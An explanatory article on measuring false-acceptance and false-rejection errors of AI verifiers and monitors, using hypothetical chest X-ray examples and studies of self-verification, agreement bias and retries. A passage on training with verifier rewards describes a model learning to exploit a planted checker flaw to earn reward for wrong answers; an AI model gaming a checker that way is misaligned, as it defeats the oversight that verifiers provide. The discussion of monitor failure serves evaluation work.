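# Reporting False-Positive and False-Negative Errors of AI Verification Components

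## What AI verification components are and the two ways they fail

An AI verification component is a part of a system that judges the output of another part. Language models write fluent answers that are often wrong, so developers have added components that check an answer before anyone relies on it. *Grading the Graders* (2026), a survey of these components, lists models trained to check reasoning step by step, schemes in which a model reviews its own work, fact checkers that use outside tools, and proof assistants, which are programs that check formal mathematical proofs.

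Any verification component can accept a wrong output or reject a correct one. In a hospital, the first mistake may leave a patient untreated, while the second wastes a clinician's time or discards a good answer. To fix a component, a developer has to know which mistake it makes.

### One X-ray, two questions

Suppose a hospital uses a vision-language model (a model that takes images as well as text) to read chest X-rays. A clinician submits an image and asks whether it shows a pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the model outputs "no". The model is the *generator* and its answer is the *candidate*. The *verifier* is the component that then checks the candidate against the image and the question, and either accepts it as correct or rejects it. When the same model generates and verifies the answer, this is called *self-verification*.

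Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, built this arrangement for medical images. They first prompt the model to act as a medical imaging expert and answer concisely. They then prompt it in a fresh context, so it has no record of having written the answer. This time it is told to act as a verification expert and give a verdict of correct or incorrect, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a brief justification.

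The verifier can also be a different model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes self-verification from verification by another model in the same family and verification by a model from a different family. The candidate can also be more than a short answer. In *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025), verifiers judged whole sequences of actions by software agents, such as an attempt to buy a phone case on a website. The verifiers chose among success, partial success and failure, and only success counted as acceptance. Most graded or scored verdicts are likewise reduced to accept or reject, because somebody has to decide whether to let the output through.

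A *monitor* is a component that watches a running system and raises an alarm when an output or behaviour looks faulty. In the hospital, it might be a program that checks each of the model's readings and sends the doubtful ones to a radiologist. A reading that raises no alarm counts as accepted.

### The table of verdict against truth

Scoring a verifier requires a judgement of which candidates were correct. The best available judgement is called the *reference standard*. For the X-ray, it could be the agreed reading of several radiologists or a later CT scan. Jin and colleagues used the reference answers that came with their datasets and did not give them to the verifier.

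Each candidate's verdict and true status place it in one of four cells. The table below shows 1,000 hypothetical X-ray readings, 200 of which are wrong.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Candidate correct** | a = 760 | b = 40 | 800 |
| **Candidate wrong** | c = 120 | d = 80 | 200 |
| **Total** | 880 | 120 | N = 1,000 |

Five quantities follow from it:

- Generator error rate = (c + d) / N = 200 / 1,000 = 20%. This is the share of candidates that are wrong before any checking.
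- False acceptance rate (FAR) = c / (c + d) = 120 / 200 = 60%. This is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts. For a monitor, it is the share of faults that the monitor misses.
- False rejection rate (FRR) = b / (a + b) = 40 / 800 = 5%. This is the share of correct candidates that the verifier rejects. For a monitor, it is the share of sound outputs that set off an alarm.
- Balanced accuracy = 1 − (FAR + FRR) / 2 = 67.5%.
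- Residual error = c / (a + c) = 120 / 880 = 13.6%. This is the share of accepted candidates that are wrong.

FAR is the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts, and FRR is the share of correct candidates that it rejects, so neither formula contains the generator error rate. Balanced accuracy is 100% minus the average of the two. A verifier that accepts everything has a FAR of 100% and an FRR of 0%, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, and a verifier that rejects everything also gets 50%. Jin and colleagues compare methods on this measure because a verifier can lower its FAR by rejecting more candidates, and balanced accuracy falls if FRR rises by more than FAR drops. They add that weighting the two errors equally does not mean that they do equal harm.

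Residual error is what matters to the clinician who receives an accepted reading, and it depends on the generator as well as the verifier. With e for the generator error rate:

Residual error = (e × FAR) / (e × FAR + (1 − e) × (1 − FRR))

Put the same verifier behind a generator that is wrong half the time, and 39% of the accepted readings are wrong instead of 13.6%. (Many papers report the complement of this figure, the share of accepted candidates that are correct, under the name *precision*.)

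That calculation simplifies by holding FAR and FRR fixed while the generator changes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. As the generators got stronger, the verifiers caught a substantially smaller share of the generators' errors, seemingly because those errors were harder to spot, and accepted only a slightly larger share of correct answers. A FAR therefore describes a verifier paired with a particular generator on a particular set of problems, and it may change when a hospital upgrades the generator but keeps the verifier.

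The table also has no cell for a missing verdict, which can occur when a model runs out of space before reaching a conclusion. Zhou and colleagues counted such a case as half an acceptance and half a rejection. Lu and colleagues discarded outputs that lacked a final answer in the required format. Both choices are defensible, but they can produce different error rates from the same outputs.

### Two meanings of "positive"

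The older names for the four cells are true positive, false positive, true negative and false negative. These names depend on what "positive" means, and the two fields that clinical AI combines use the word in opposite ways.

In papers on verifiers, "positive" means accepted, so a false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier passed. Jin et al., Lu et al., Zhou et al. and Andrade et al. all follow this convention. Diagnostic testing and monitoring use "positive" to mean that a disease or fault was flagged, so a false positive there is a false alarm.

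*Sensitivity* and *specificity* inherit the problem. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that a test calls positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative cases that it calls negative. Swap the meaning of positive and the two trade places. Here is the same table of 1,000 readings under each convention:

| | Positive = accepted (verifier papers) | Positive = flagged (diagnostic tests, monitors) |
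|---|---|---|
| 760 correct, accepted | True positives | True negatives |
| 40 correct, rejected | False negatives | False positives (false alarms) |
| 120 wrong, accepted | False positives | False negatives (missed faults) |
| 80 wrong, rejected | True negatives | True positives |
| False positive rate | 120 / 200 = 60% | 40 / 800 = 5% |
| Sensitivity | 760 / 800 = 95% | 80 / 200 = 40% |
| Specificity | 80 / 200 = 40% | 760 / 800 = 95% |
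| Balanced accuracy | 67.5% | 67.5% |

A vendor could truthfully say this verifier has 95% sensitivity. A hospital buyer used to diagnostic tests would probably think it catches 95% of wrong readings, when it catches 40%.

In medicine, "positive" has a third meaning, because an X-ray reading is itself positive or negative for a disease. Jin and colleagues warn that "positive" in their rates refers to the verifier's acceptance, not to the presence of a clinical condition. If the lung in the case above has in fact collapsed, a radiologist would call the generator's answer of "no pneumothorax" a false negative. If the verifier accepts that answer, a verifier paper counts the same missed pneumothorax as a false positive, and both labels are correct.

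From here on, a *false acceptance* is a wrong candidate that the verifier accepts, and a *false rejection* is a correct candidate that it rejects, even where a source uses different terms.

### Why checking looked easier than solving

Researchers hope that a model can grade its own answers because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost none to check. Similarly, factoring a large number is hard, but anyone can multiply the proposed factors to check them. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to chains of reasoning, where a generator has to find a whole sequence of deductions that leads to the answer, while a verifier only has to confirm that each step follows. An early paper, *Large Language Models are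 Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022), concluded that large models could assess their own conclusions accurately.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, disputed the inference. The claim that checking is easier comes from computational complexity theory, which concerns the number of steps an algorithm needs. They argue that this number should hardly matter if a language model is mostly retrieving something close to what it saw in training. They tested GPT-4 on arithmetic puzzles, planning problems and graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. A program can check a colouring with one pass over the links. Even so, letting GPT-4 criticise and revise its own answers made results worse in almost all domains, largely because it rejected many valid solutions.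 Performance improved substantially when a reliable external program did the checking.

In *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023), GPT-4 wrongly rejected 98 of 100 optimal colourings. It typically claimed that two points of the same colour were linked when they were not. GPT-4 is an old model, so these numbers are not a guide to how current models perform. But the results do show that a verifier can be bad at checking a task that is trivial to check in principle.

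Checking is also hard in principle for some tasks. *Hallucination Stations* (2025) gives the example of the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Confirming that a route visits every city is quick, but confirming that no shorter route exists can take exponential time.

Most medical questions are questions of knowledge rather than puzzles of either sort, and for these the evidence is mixed. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that "Is Paris the capital of France?" demands less of a model than "What is the capital of France?" because it needs only a yes or a no. They taught invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, to models from four families and found that the models could consistently verify a fact before they could produce it. After further training on a changed version of a fact, however,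 the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as well. This false acceptance results from training and is worrying in medicine, where recommendations are often revised.

Across 37 models and nine sets of problems, Lu and colleagues found that verification helped most on mathematics and logic. It helped less on factual and specialist questions, and they reason that confirming an answer to these takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. Self-verification added little on any kind of task. They suggest this is partly because recent reasoning models already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family and 73% of those from DeepSeek, compared with 1–2% for two older families.

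The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their wrong candidates came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues mainly studied answers proposed by a user, and they note that the choice of wrong answer matters a lot, since "London" is harder to reject as the capital of France than "Banana". In self-verification, the model itself produced every wrong candidate, presumably because it judged the answer plausible, so these are likely to be the hardest errors for it to catch.

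The old observation that checking an answer is easier than producing one may hold least well for reading images. Jin and colleagues contrast this task with solving an equation, where the checker can substitute the proposed solution and see whether the two sides match. A proposed reading of an X-ray allows no such test. To check "no pneumothorax", the verifier has to look for the edge of a collapsed lung, as the generator did. The check can become a second attempt at the same problem, but with a plausible answer already supplied, and models tend to approve what they are shown, which Andrade and colleagues call *agreement bias*. Some mistakes would still be easy to catch. If the question was about the right lung and the answer describes the left, a verifier can reject it without examining the image. Checking whether the lung has collapsed does require examining the image again, and in self-verification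 the same model does this both times.

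## What a single accuracy figure hides

A hospital choosing between two verifiers will probably see only the accuracy of each. This is the share of verdicts that were right, or (a + d) / N in the table of verdict against truth. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes it as perhaps the most widely used metric of its kind. Accuracy combines the two error rates into one number, with weights that depend on the generator.

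### Accuracy is a weighted average

A verifier gives the right verdict on a share 1 − FAR of the wrong candidates and a share 1 − FRR of the correct ones. With e for the generator error rate, wrong candidates make up a share e of the total, so:

Accuracy = e × (1 − FAR) + (1 − e) × (1 − FRR)

If the generator is good, its error rate e is small, and the verifier's accuracy depends almost entirely on how it handles correct candidates. A verifier that accepts everything has an accuracy of 1 − e, so it scores 90% when the generator is right 90% of the time, even though it catches no errors.

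Medical testing has the same problem. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* derives the accuracy of a diagnostic test as an average of its sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how many people with and without the disease are in the study. The accuracy therefore depends partly on which patients the researchers include.

### Two verifiers with the same accuracy

In the hospital example, 200 of the 1,000 X-ray readings are wrong. Verifier A, from the earlier table, has a FAR of 60% and an FRR of 5%. Verifier B has a FAR of 12% and an FRR of 17%.

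| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings accepted | 60% of 200 = 120 | 12% of 200 = 24 |
| Wrong readings rejected | 80 | 176 |
| Correct readings accepted | 760 | 664 |
| Correct readings rejected | 5% of 800 = 40 | 17% of 800 = 136 |
| Accuracy | 840 / 1,000 = 84% | 840 / 1,000 = 84% |
| Residual error | 120 / 880 = 13.6% | 24 / 688 = 3.5% |
| Share of all readings rejected | 120 / 1,000 = 12% | 312 / 1,000 = 31% |

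Each verifier makes 160 mistakes. Three quarters of A's mistakes are wrong readings that reach a clinician, while 85% of B's are correct readings that it holds back. About one in seven of the readings that A accepts is wrong, compared with one in 29 for B. But with B, nearly a third of all readings need another look, so a hospital short of radiologists might not be able to use it. A hospital that acts on accepted readings without further review probably shouldn't use A.

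The tie at 84% also depends on the generator's error rate. If the generator errs 40% of the time, A's accuracy falls to 73% and B's rises to 85%. If it errs 10% of the time, A scores 89.5% and B 83.5%, while the verifier that accepts everything scores higher than both, at 90%. Each verifier's FAR and FRR are the same in all these cases. A vendor can therefore make A look better than B by testing them on easy X-rays, where the generator makes fewer errors.

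Some real verifiers are as lenient as A, and others are stricter than B. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed public records of eight language models judging answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A judge picked at random accepted 51% of wrong answers (the FAR) and rejected 7% of correct ones (the FRR). Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, cite a model, trained to score maths answers, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

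### What the other summary figures leave out

Because accuracy misleads when most candidates are correct, researchers often report other measures. The usual ones are below, calculated for the same 1,000 readings. Two appear twice because their values depend on whether "positive" means accepted or flagged.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision (positive = accepted) | 86.4% | 96.5% | 80.0% |
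| Precision (positive = flagged) | 66.7% | 56.4% | undefined |
| F1 (positive = accepted) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| F1 (positive = flagged) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 67.5% | 85.5% | 50.0% |

If "positive" means accepted, *precision* is 100% minus residual error, and it doesn't show how much the verifier rejected. A verifier that accepted one very safe reading and rejected the other 999 would have a precision of 100%.

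*F1* combines precision with *recall*, the share of truly positive cases that the verifier labels positive. Collot and colleagues point out that F1 ignores true negatives. In verifier papers, those are the wrong candidates that the verifier caught, and catching them is the reason for having a verifier. A scores slightly higher than B when "positive" means accepted, and B scores about the same as accepting everything, but B scores much higher than A when "positive" means flagged. Recall alone is no safer, since it equals 1 − FRR in verifier papers, and Andrade and colleagues found that a web-agent verifier with recall above 90% still approved too much flawed behaviour.

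*Cohen's kappa* measures the verifier's agreement with the reference standard beyond chance. It is (accuracy − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where chance agreement is the accuracy a verifier would get by accepting the same proportion of candidates at random. B has the higher kappa in the table. But if the generator improves until it errs only 2% of the time, and both verifiers' error rates stay the same, B's kappa drops from 0.59 to 0.14, below A's 0.18. Collot and colleagues object to kappa for this reason, and because correcting for chance makes little sense when the true answers are known.

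The *area under the ROC curve* applies to verifiers that give a score. The developer picks a threshold, and the system accepts every candidate that scores above it. The ROC curve plots the share of correct candidates accepted against FAR for every possible threshold. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) defines the area under it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The area doesn't depend on which threshold the developer picks, but a hospital has to run the verifier at a particular one. A and B could even be the same model with a lenient and a strict threshold, and they would then have the same area under the curve.

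Pooling can also inflate the area. Iyengar examined a model that scored software patches written by an AI agent. The area was 0.79 with all tasks pooled but 0.75 within a task. Patches for easy tasks tended to get high scores, which raised the pooled figure but didn't help anyone choose between two patches for the same bug.

Balanced accuracy does best of these, because the generator error rate doesn't enter into it. But it contains only the sum of the two error rates, so very different verifiers can share a value. Each of these has a balanced accuracy of 85.5%:

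| FAR | FRR | Residual error | Readings rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0% | 6.8% | 14% |
| 12% | 17% | 3.5% | 31% |
| 0% | 29% | 0% | 43% |

How much these differences matter depends on what happens after the verdict.

### Retrying until the verifier accepts

Many systems discard a rejected answer, ask the generator for another, and stop at the first one that the verifier accepts. If the answers are independent and equally likely to be right, retrying won't weed out the errors, however many retries are allowed.

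Let s be the chance that the verifier accepts any given draw, so that s = e × FAR + (1 − e) × (1 − FRR). For the system to output a wrong answer on draw n, the verifier has to reject the first n − 1 draws, and draw n has to be wrong and accepted. The probability of that is (1 − s)^(n−1) × e × FAR. Adding this up over all values of n gives:

Probability of a wrong output = (e × FAR) / s

This follows from the residual error formula. With verifier A, 13.6% of accepted outputs are wrong whether the system never retries or retries without limit. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same result and adds that the average number of draws is 1 / s, which is 1.14 for A and 1.45 for B. Retrying repairs false rejections but takes some extra computing. It also replaces the missing answers with new ones, some of which are wrong. Without retries, A delivers 120 wrong readings and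 leaves 120 X-rays with no accepted reading. With retries, every X-ray gets a reading and 136 of the readings are wrong.

The problem is worse in practice because real questions differ in difficulty. Suppose the generator always reads 800 of the X-rays correctly and always misreads the other 200. If the system retries until A accepts a reading, 200 of the final readings are still wrong, so the residual error is 20%, the same as with no verifier. B would leave the same error but take more draws.

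Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed a milder version of this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had language models write 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The original unit tests (small automatic checks) served as the verifier, and a much larger set of tests served as the reference standard. The share of wrong programs getting through rose with the number of attempts, because the models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts and the hard ones remained. They then counted a correct program as a gain of 1 and a wrong one that passed as a loss of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. With a loss of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown. With a high enough loss, the best number was zero. The mechanism doesn't depend on the model, though these were 2024 models and the rise was much slower for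 some than for others.

*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar limit in mathematics, where the gap between automatic and manual grading persisted no matter how many solutions the models produced.

False acceptances do the most harm relative to false rejections when most attempts fail. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems in maths, coding and formal proof. With a perfect verifier, using past results to pick out the solvable problems raised the share solved on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. Bae then added verifier errors on four hard sets. A false rejection rate of 20% left the gain roughly intact or increased it. A false acceptance rate of 2% cut the gain by about 40%, and one of 5% almost erased it. A problem leaves the queue once the verifier accepts an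 answer to it, right or wrong. At a 5% false acceptance rate, a problem that the model can't solve has a 56% chance (1 − 0.95^16) of leaving with a wrong answer within 16 attempts. Because the models got only 1–9% of attempts right, even a low false acceptance rate could produce more wrong acceptances than right ones.

None of this makes false rejections free. When a system has only one attempt, it can't recover from them. Iyengar found that an agent fixing software bugs succeeded on 32.5% of tasks with no verifier. Filtering its single attempt through a verifier lowered this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct patches and there was nothing to put in their place. (Iyengar counts an empty-handed system as a failure. A hospital might prefer no reading to a wrong one.)

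A developer might instead ask several judges and take a majority vote. Iyengar shows that, when the system can retry many times, voting raises residual error if it increases the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. On MATH-500, going from one judge call to nine did this slightly, raising FAR from 50.7% to 53.4% and the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, voting cut FAR by a quarter and raised the system's success rate by up to 4.8 percentage points. Voting seems to help only when the judges don't tend to make the same mistakes.

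A stricter threshold is the more direct remedy, but it requires more draws. Dorner and colleagues prove that how far it can reduce residual error depends on the shape of the ROC curve near a FAR of zero, and that this shape can't be inferred from the results of a few draws. Two verifiers may perform identically at lenient thresholds but differently at strict ones.

Papers on retries also use "false positive" for two different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false positives, measured as the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is residual error. Iyengar reports that the false positive rate rises as models get stronger, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o on HumanEval tasks, but this is the share of wrong programs that pass, which is FAR. Both results can hold because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs, while the ones it does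 write are more likely to pass. A reader given only a "false positive rate" could not tell that the results are compatible.

### Using verdicts to train a model

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several answers to a question, a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of what happens when the checker is wrong.

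Programs that compare an answer with an answer key mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format, whereas language models acting as judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model checking the same kind of answer rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some language model judges sometimes accept even meaningless text.

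In the simplest case, errors strike at random. A wrong answer then earns an average reward of FAR and a correct answer earns 1 − FRR. Training compares each answer with the others in its group, so what drives learning is the difference between the two:

J = 1 − FAR − FRR

This quantity, *Youden's J*, equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. It is 0.35 for verifier A and 0.71 for verifier B. In theory, a model learns more slowly as J shrinks, learns nothing when J is zero, and learns to give wrong answers when J is negative.

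Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. In experiments by Lv that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were wrong, compared with 75.9% when every reward was right. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% were wrong. Even when errors are random, J doesn't fully determine how well a model learns. Rad used checkers that all had a J of 0.3 to train models to write code. The models scored 16.0 when most of the checker's errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 when the reward had no errors.

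The difference is much larger when the model can learn to cause the false acceptance. Egashira and colleagues planted a flaw in a checker for arithmetic tasks, so that it accepted any answer containing a particular word. The trained model got 0.6% of tasks right on its first attempt, compared with 85.6% for a model trained without the flaw. A false rejection wastes some training by withholding a deserved reward, whereas a false acceptance rewards a wrong answer and teaches the model to produce more like it. A rare error that the model can learn to trigger can therefore do more damage than a common random one, so even FAR and FRR together don't fully describe a checker used for training.

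Error rates can also change during training. When a weak judge graded answers against medical marking criteria, it was wrong about 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training and 65% later. A strong judge showed no such trend. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend that researchers measure the checker's errors on the model's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. They ask for either the two error rates or J with an uncertainty interval. Accepting J without the two rates seems too lenient, because their own review includes evidence of checkers with the same J and different results.

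The evidence for this is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Using verdicts as alarms for staff

In a hospital, the verifier may be a monitor whose rejections appear as alarms. A person has to respond to these alarms, and the false-positive and false-negative rates affect that person differently.

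Each false rejection raises a false alarm. Staff who hear many false alarms tend to respond slowly or stop responding, a problem called *alarm fatigue* that is well known in hospitals from bedside monitors. A third of A's alarms are false (40 of 120), as are 44% of B's (136 of 312). These proportions rise as the generator improves. Suppose the hospital upgrades to a generator that misreads only 20 of the 1,000 X-rays, while each verifier's FAR and FRR stay the same. A now raises 57 alarms, of which 49 are false, and B raises about 184, of which about 167 are false. A radiologist checking B's alarms would find nothing wrong about nine times out of ten.

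B flags 88% of wrong readings and A flags 40%, but false alarms can cancel B's advantage. If they wear staff down until staff act on fewer than 45% of B's true alarms, more errors will get through than with A and a fully attentive staff (0.88 × 0.45 ≈ 0.40).

False acceptances cause harm because a clinician who sees no alarm may take this as confirmation and stop checking the reading, which is *misplaced trust*. Suppose clinicians investigate every alarm properly but no longer check readings without one. They then miss all 120 of the wrong readings that A accepts. If they would have caught more than 40% of the 200 errors by themselves, the hospital would be better off without the monitor. For B, the threshold is 88%, so relying on the absence of an alarm is much less dangerous.

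Iyengar, Bae, and Stroebl and colleagues compared verdicts with reference answers without involving staff, so their results don't show how strongly clinicians react in either direction. A hospital would need to observe its own staff, and it would need FAR and FRR separately to interpret what it saw. It couldn't tell from an accuracy of 84% whether to expect too many alarms or too few.

### Whether two numbers can rank verifiers

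Collot and colleagues argue that reporting two rates can fail to show which of two verifiers is better, because each may do better on a different rate. They recommend balanced accuracy instead.

Their reasoning is sound for their purpose, which is choosing a judge to compare language models, for example on how often each breaks a safety rule. They show that an imperfect judge multiplies the true difference between two models by exactly J, so a judge with a higher J preserves more of the difference. If one model breaks the rule 10 percentage points more often than another, a judge with a J of 0.6 will on average find a gap of 6 points. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges, choosing by balanced accuracy yielded the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

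A hospital has a different problem, because it has to live with the consequences of each error. It can state those consequences as a cost ratio. Let R be the number of false rejections that would be as bad as one false acceptance. Using the original generator, the total cost per 1,000 readings, in units of one false rejection, is:

- Verifier A: 120 × R + 40
- Verifier B: 24 × R + 136

If R is 1, both cost 160, which is the tie in accuracy over again. If R is 10, A costs 1,240 and B costs 376. B is the better choice whenever a false acceptance is worse than a false rejection. For any two verifiers where A has the higher FAR and B has the higher FRR, the break-even point is:

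R = ((1 − e) / e) × (FRR of B − FRR of A) / (FAR of A − FAR of B)

With the upgraded generator, which errs 2% of the time, the break-even point rises from 1 to 12.25. B is then worth having only if a wrong reading that reaches a clinician is more than 12 times as bad as a needless review. A hospital that upgrades its generator should recalculate the break-even point with newly measured error rates.

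Each single figure also assumes a value of R, the relative weight of the two kinds of error, that nobody at the hospital chose. Ranking by accuracy sets R to 1. Ranking by balanced accuracy sets it to (1 − e) / e, which is 4 when the generator errs 20% of the time and 49 when it errs 2% of the time.

In one example, Collot and colleagues compared two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. Judge A missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B missed 36 and raised 69. They call Judge A the correct choice because it has the higher balanced accuracy. But switching to Judge B would avoid 64 false alarms and miss 16 more violations, or four fewer false alarms for each additional miss. Anyone who would accept that trade should prefer Judge B. Balanced accuracy favours Judge A because it gives one miss the same weight as about 11 false alarms.

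People will disagree about R, and a single value may not exist. Missing a collapsed lung is far worse than missing a healed rib fracture, but each counts as one false acceptance. Stroebl and colleagues had no evidence of the right ratio for software either, so they showed results for several. Hospitals could reasonably do the same, since a buyer only needs to judge whether R is above or below the break-even point. In the original comparison, this means deciding whether it is worse to pass on a wrong reading or to have someone recheck a correct one, which most clinicians could answer at once. When one verifier has both the lower FAR and the lower FRR, it is the better choice at any value of R.

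A more serious limit of this method is that it ignores review capacity. The sum gives the 300th needless review the same weight as the first. A department that has time to recheck only 150 of every 1,000 readings can't use verifier B as it stands, however high it sets R, because B would send it 312.

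## How agreement bias is measured

Agreement bias skews a verifier's errors towards false acceptance. Measuring it requires a large set of correct and incorrect candidates, a reference standard that can distinguish them, and a statistic that shows the direction of the errors. Andrade and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested for this bias with software agents.

### Judging 1,300 attempts at computer tasks

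The verifiers judged *trajectories*, each the record of an agent's attempt at a task, made up of screenshots and the agent's actions. Of about 1,300 trajectories, 910 came from VisualWebArena, a set of tasks on simulated shopping, classified-advert and forum websites. The rest came from OSWorld, a set of tasks in ordinary desktop programs. The agents failed 53% of the web tasks and 78% of the desktop tasks, so the verifiers had many failures to detect.

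Scripts that came with the tasks served as the reference standard. Each script checked whether an attempt produced the required result, using information the verifier didn't have. Some of the web scripts were faulty. A few tasks had no valid answer, and their scripts could give full marks to an agent that had done nothing. Other scripts searched a whole page for a picture of the right object, so an unrelated thumbnail could pass. Others required a step that wasn't in the instructions, such as opening the product's page.

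Andrade and colleagues repaired the faults that they could fix without subjective judgement, then compared the scripts with human verdicts on attempts from another project. The original scripts accepted 58% of the attempts that people judged successful, and the repaired ones accepted 92%. The share of failures that the scripts rejected rose from 96% to 100%. When a script wrongly fails a good attempt, a verifier's correct acceptance looks like a false one, so the original scripts would have overstated the verifiers' agreement bias.

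The repaired scripts can still pass attempts that should fail. In one task, the agent had to find the location given in an advert. It answered without opening the advert and happened to be right. Both the script and the verifier passed the attempt, although the verifier cited a product page that the agent had never visited. Because the two agreed, the study scored the verifier's baseless verdict as correct.

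The researchers also fixed bugs in the websites and built a stronger web agent, because an attempt that ends in an error page or an endless loop is easy to reject. Long failures were also easier to reject. On the desktop tasks, three verifiers had an average FAR of 59% for attempts of up to 10 steps and 11% for attempts of more than 30. By that point the agent had usually stopped making progress, and only 2% of these long attempts succeeded. They made up 42% of the desktop set, so the overall FAR of 30% is a poor guide to how the verifiers handle short, plausible failures.

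### How often the verifiers approved failures

The main experiment covered 12 models. Two of them were tested both with and without *thinking*, in which a model writes out long reasoning before it answers, for a total of 14 configurations. The table shows six of these, with web and desktop tasks combined. The last three columns are for Self-Grounded Verification (SGV), a remedy explained below.

| Verifier | FAR | FRR | Accuracy | FAR with SGV | FRR with SGV | Accuracy with SGV |
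|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 66% | 4% | 55% | 49% | 10% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 60% | 4% | 60% | 35% | 8% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 56% | 8% | 60% | 46% | 11% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45% | 6% | 68% | 24% | 12% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 10% | 74% | 22% | 13% | 81% |
| GPT-5 with thinking | 22% | 14% | 81% | 13% | 15% | 86% |

GPT-4.1 Mini accepted 96% of the successful attempts but caught only 40% of the failures. GPT-5 with thinking did best overall, accepting 86% of successes and catching 78% of failures. In all 14 configurations, the false acceptance rate was higher than the false rejection rate.

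GPT-5's FAR is lower partly because it is stricter, as it also rejected more than three times as many correct attempts as GPT-4.1 Mini. But it was better at distinguishing correct attempts from incorrect ones, with a balanced accuracy of 82% compared with 68%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't measure agreement bias in the newest models.

The bias also depends on which model made the attempt. On web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash as a verifier had a FAR of 53% when the agent ran on the same model and 37% when it ran on either of two weaker models. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash had a FAR of 72% on the Gemini 2.5 agent's attempts. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that stronger generators make errors that are harder to spot.

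### Votes, labels and thresholds

Taking the majority of several verdicts barely changed FAR when Andrade and colleagues tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With eight verdicts per trajectory, FAR went from 53% to 52% on web tasks and from 37% to 38% on desktop tasks. Voting didn't help with thinking switched on either.

On failed web attempts, a randomly drawn verdict was right only 48% of the time. A majority vote left many of these errors uncorrected because the model's most frequent verdict was wrong. Adding other models to the panel may not help much either. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine leading judges overlapped so much that they were worth about two independent votes.

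The choice of labels made more difference. When the researchers removed the middle label, partial success, leaving only success and failure, FAR on web tasks rose from 53% to 64% while FRR stayed at 10%. On desktop tasks, FAR rose only from 37% to 39%. A model that rarely labels attempts as failures can still label a doubtful one as a partial success, which the system rejects. Using more than three labels made no meaningful difference.

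The tests covered at least 28 prompt templates, including ones that used scores from 1 to 10, lists of true-or-false statements, and reworded or reordered options. Verdicts tended to cluster at the favourable end whatever the template. When a template offered "uncertain" as an answer, the models rarely chose it, even for ambiguous attempts.

This clustering makes it hard to apply a stricter threshold, which would otherwise be the simplest way to lower FAR. When the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, 74% of the trajectories landed in the top tenth of the scale. No threshold can separate trajectories with the same score. Recalibrating the scores with 605 labelled trajectories only lowered FAR from 63% to 60%.

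Recalibration worked better when the score was the share of favourable verdicts out of eight. FAR fell from 59% to 32%, though FRR rose from 8% to 23%. A hospital could do the same, but it would need hundreds of labelled cases and eight model calls per candidate.

### Self-Grounded Verification

SGV splits the check into two prompts. In the first, the model sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how such a task is usually done. In the second, it sees that description and the agent's whole trajectory, and gives a verdict.

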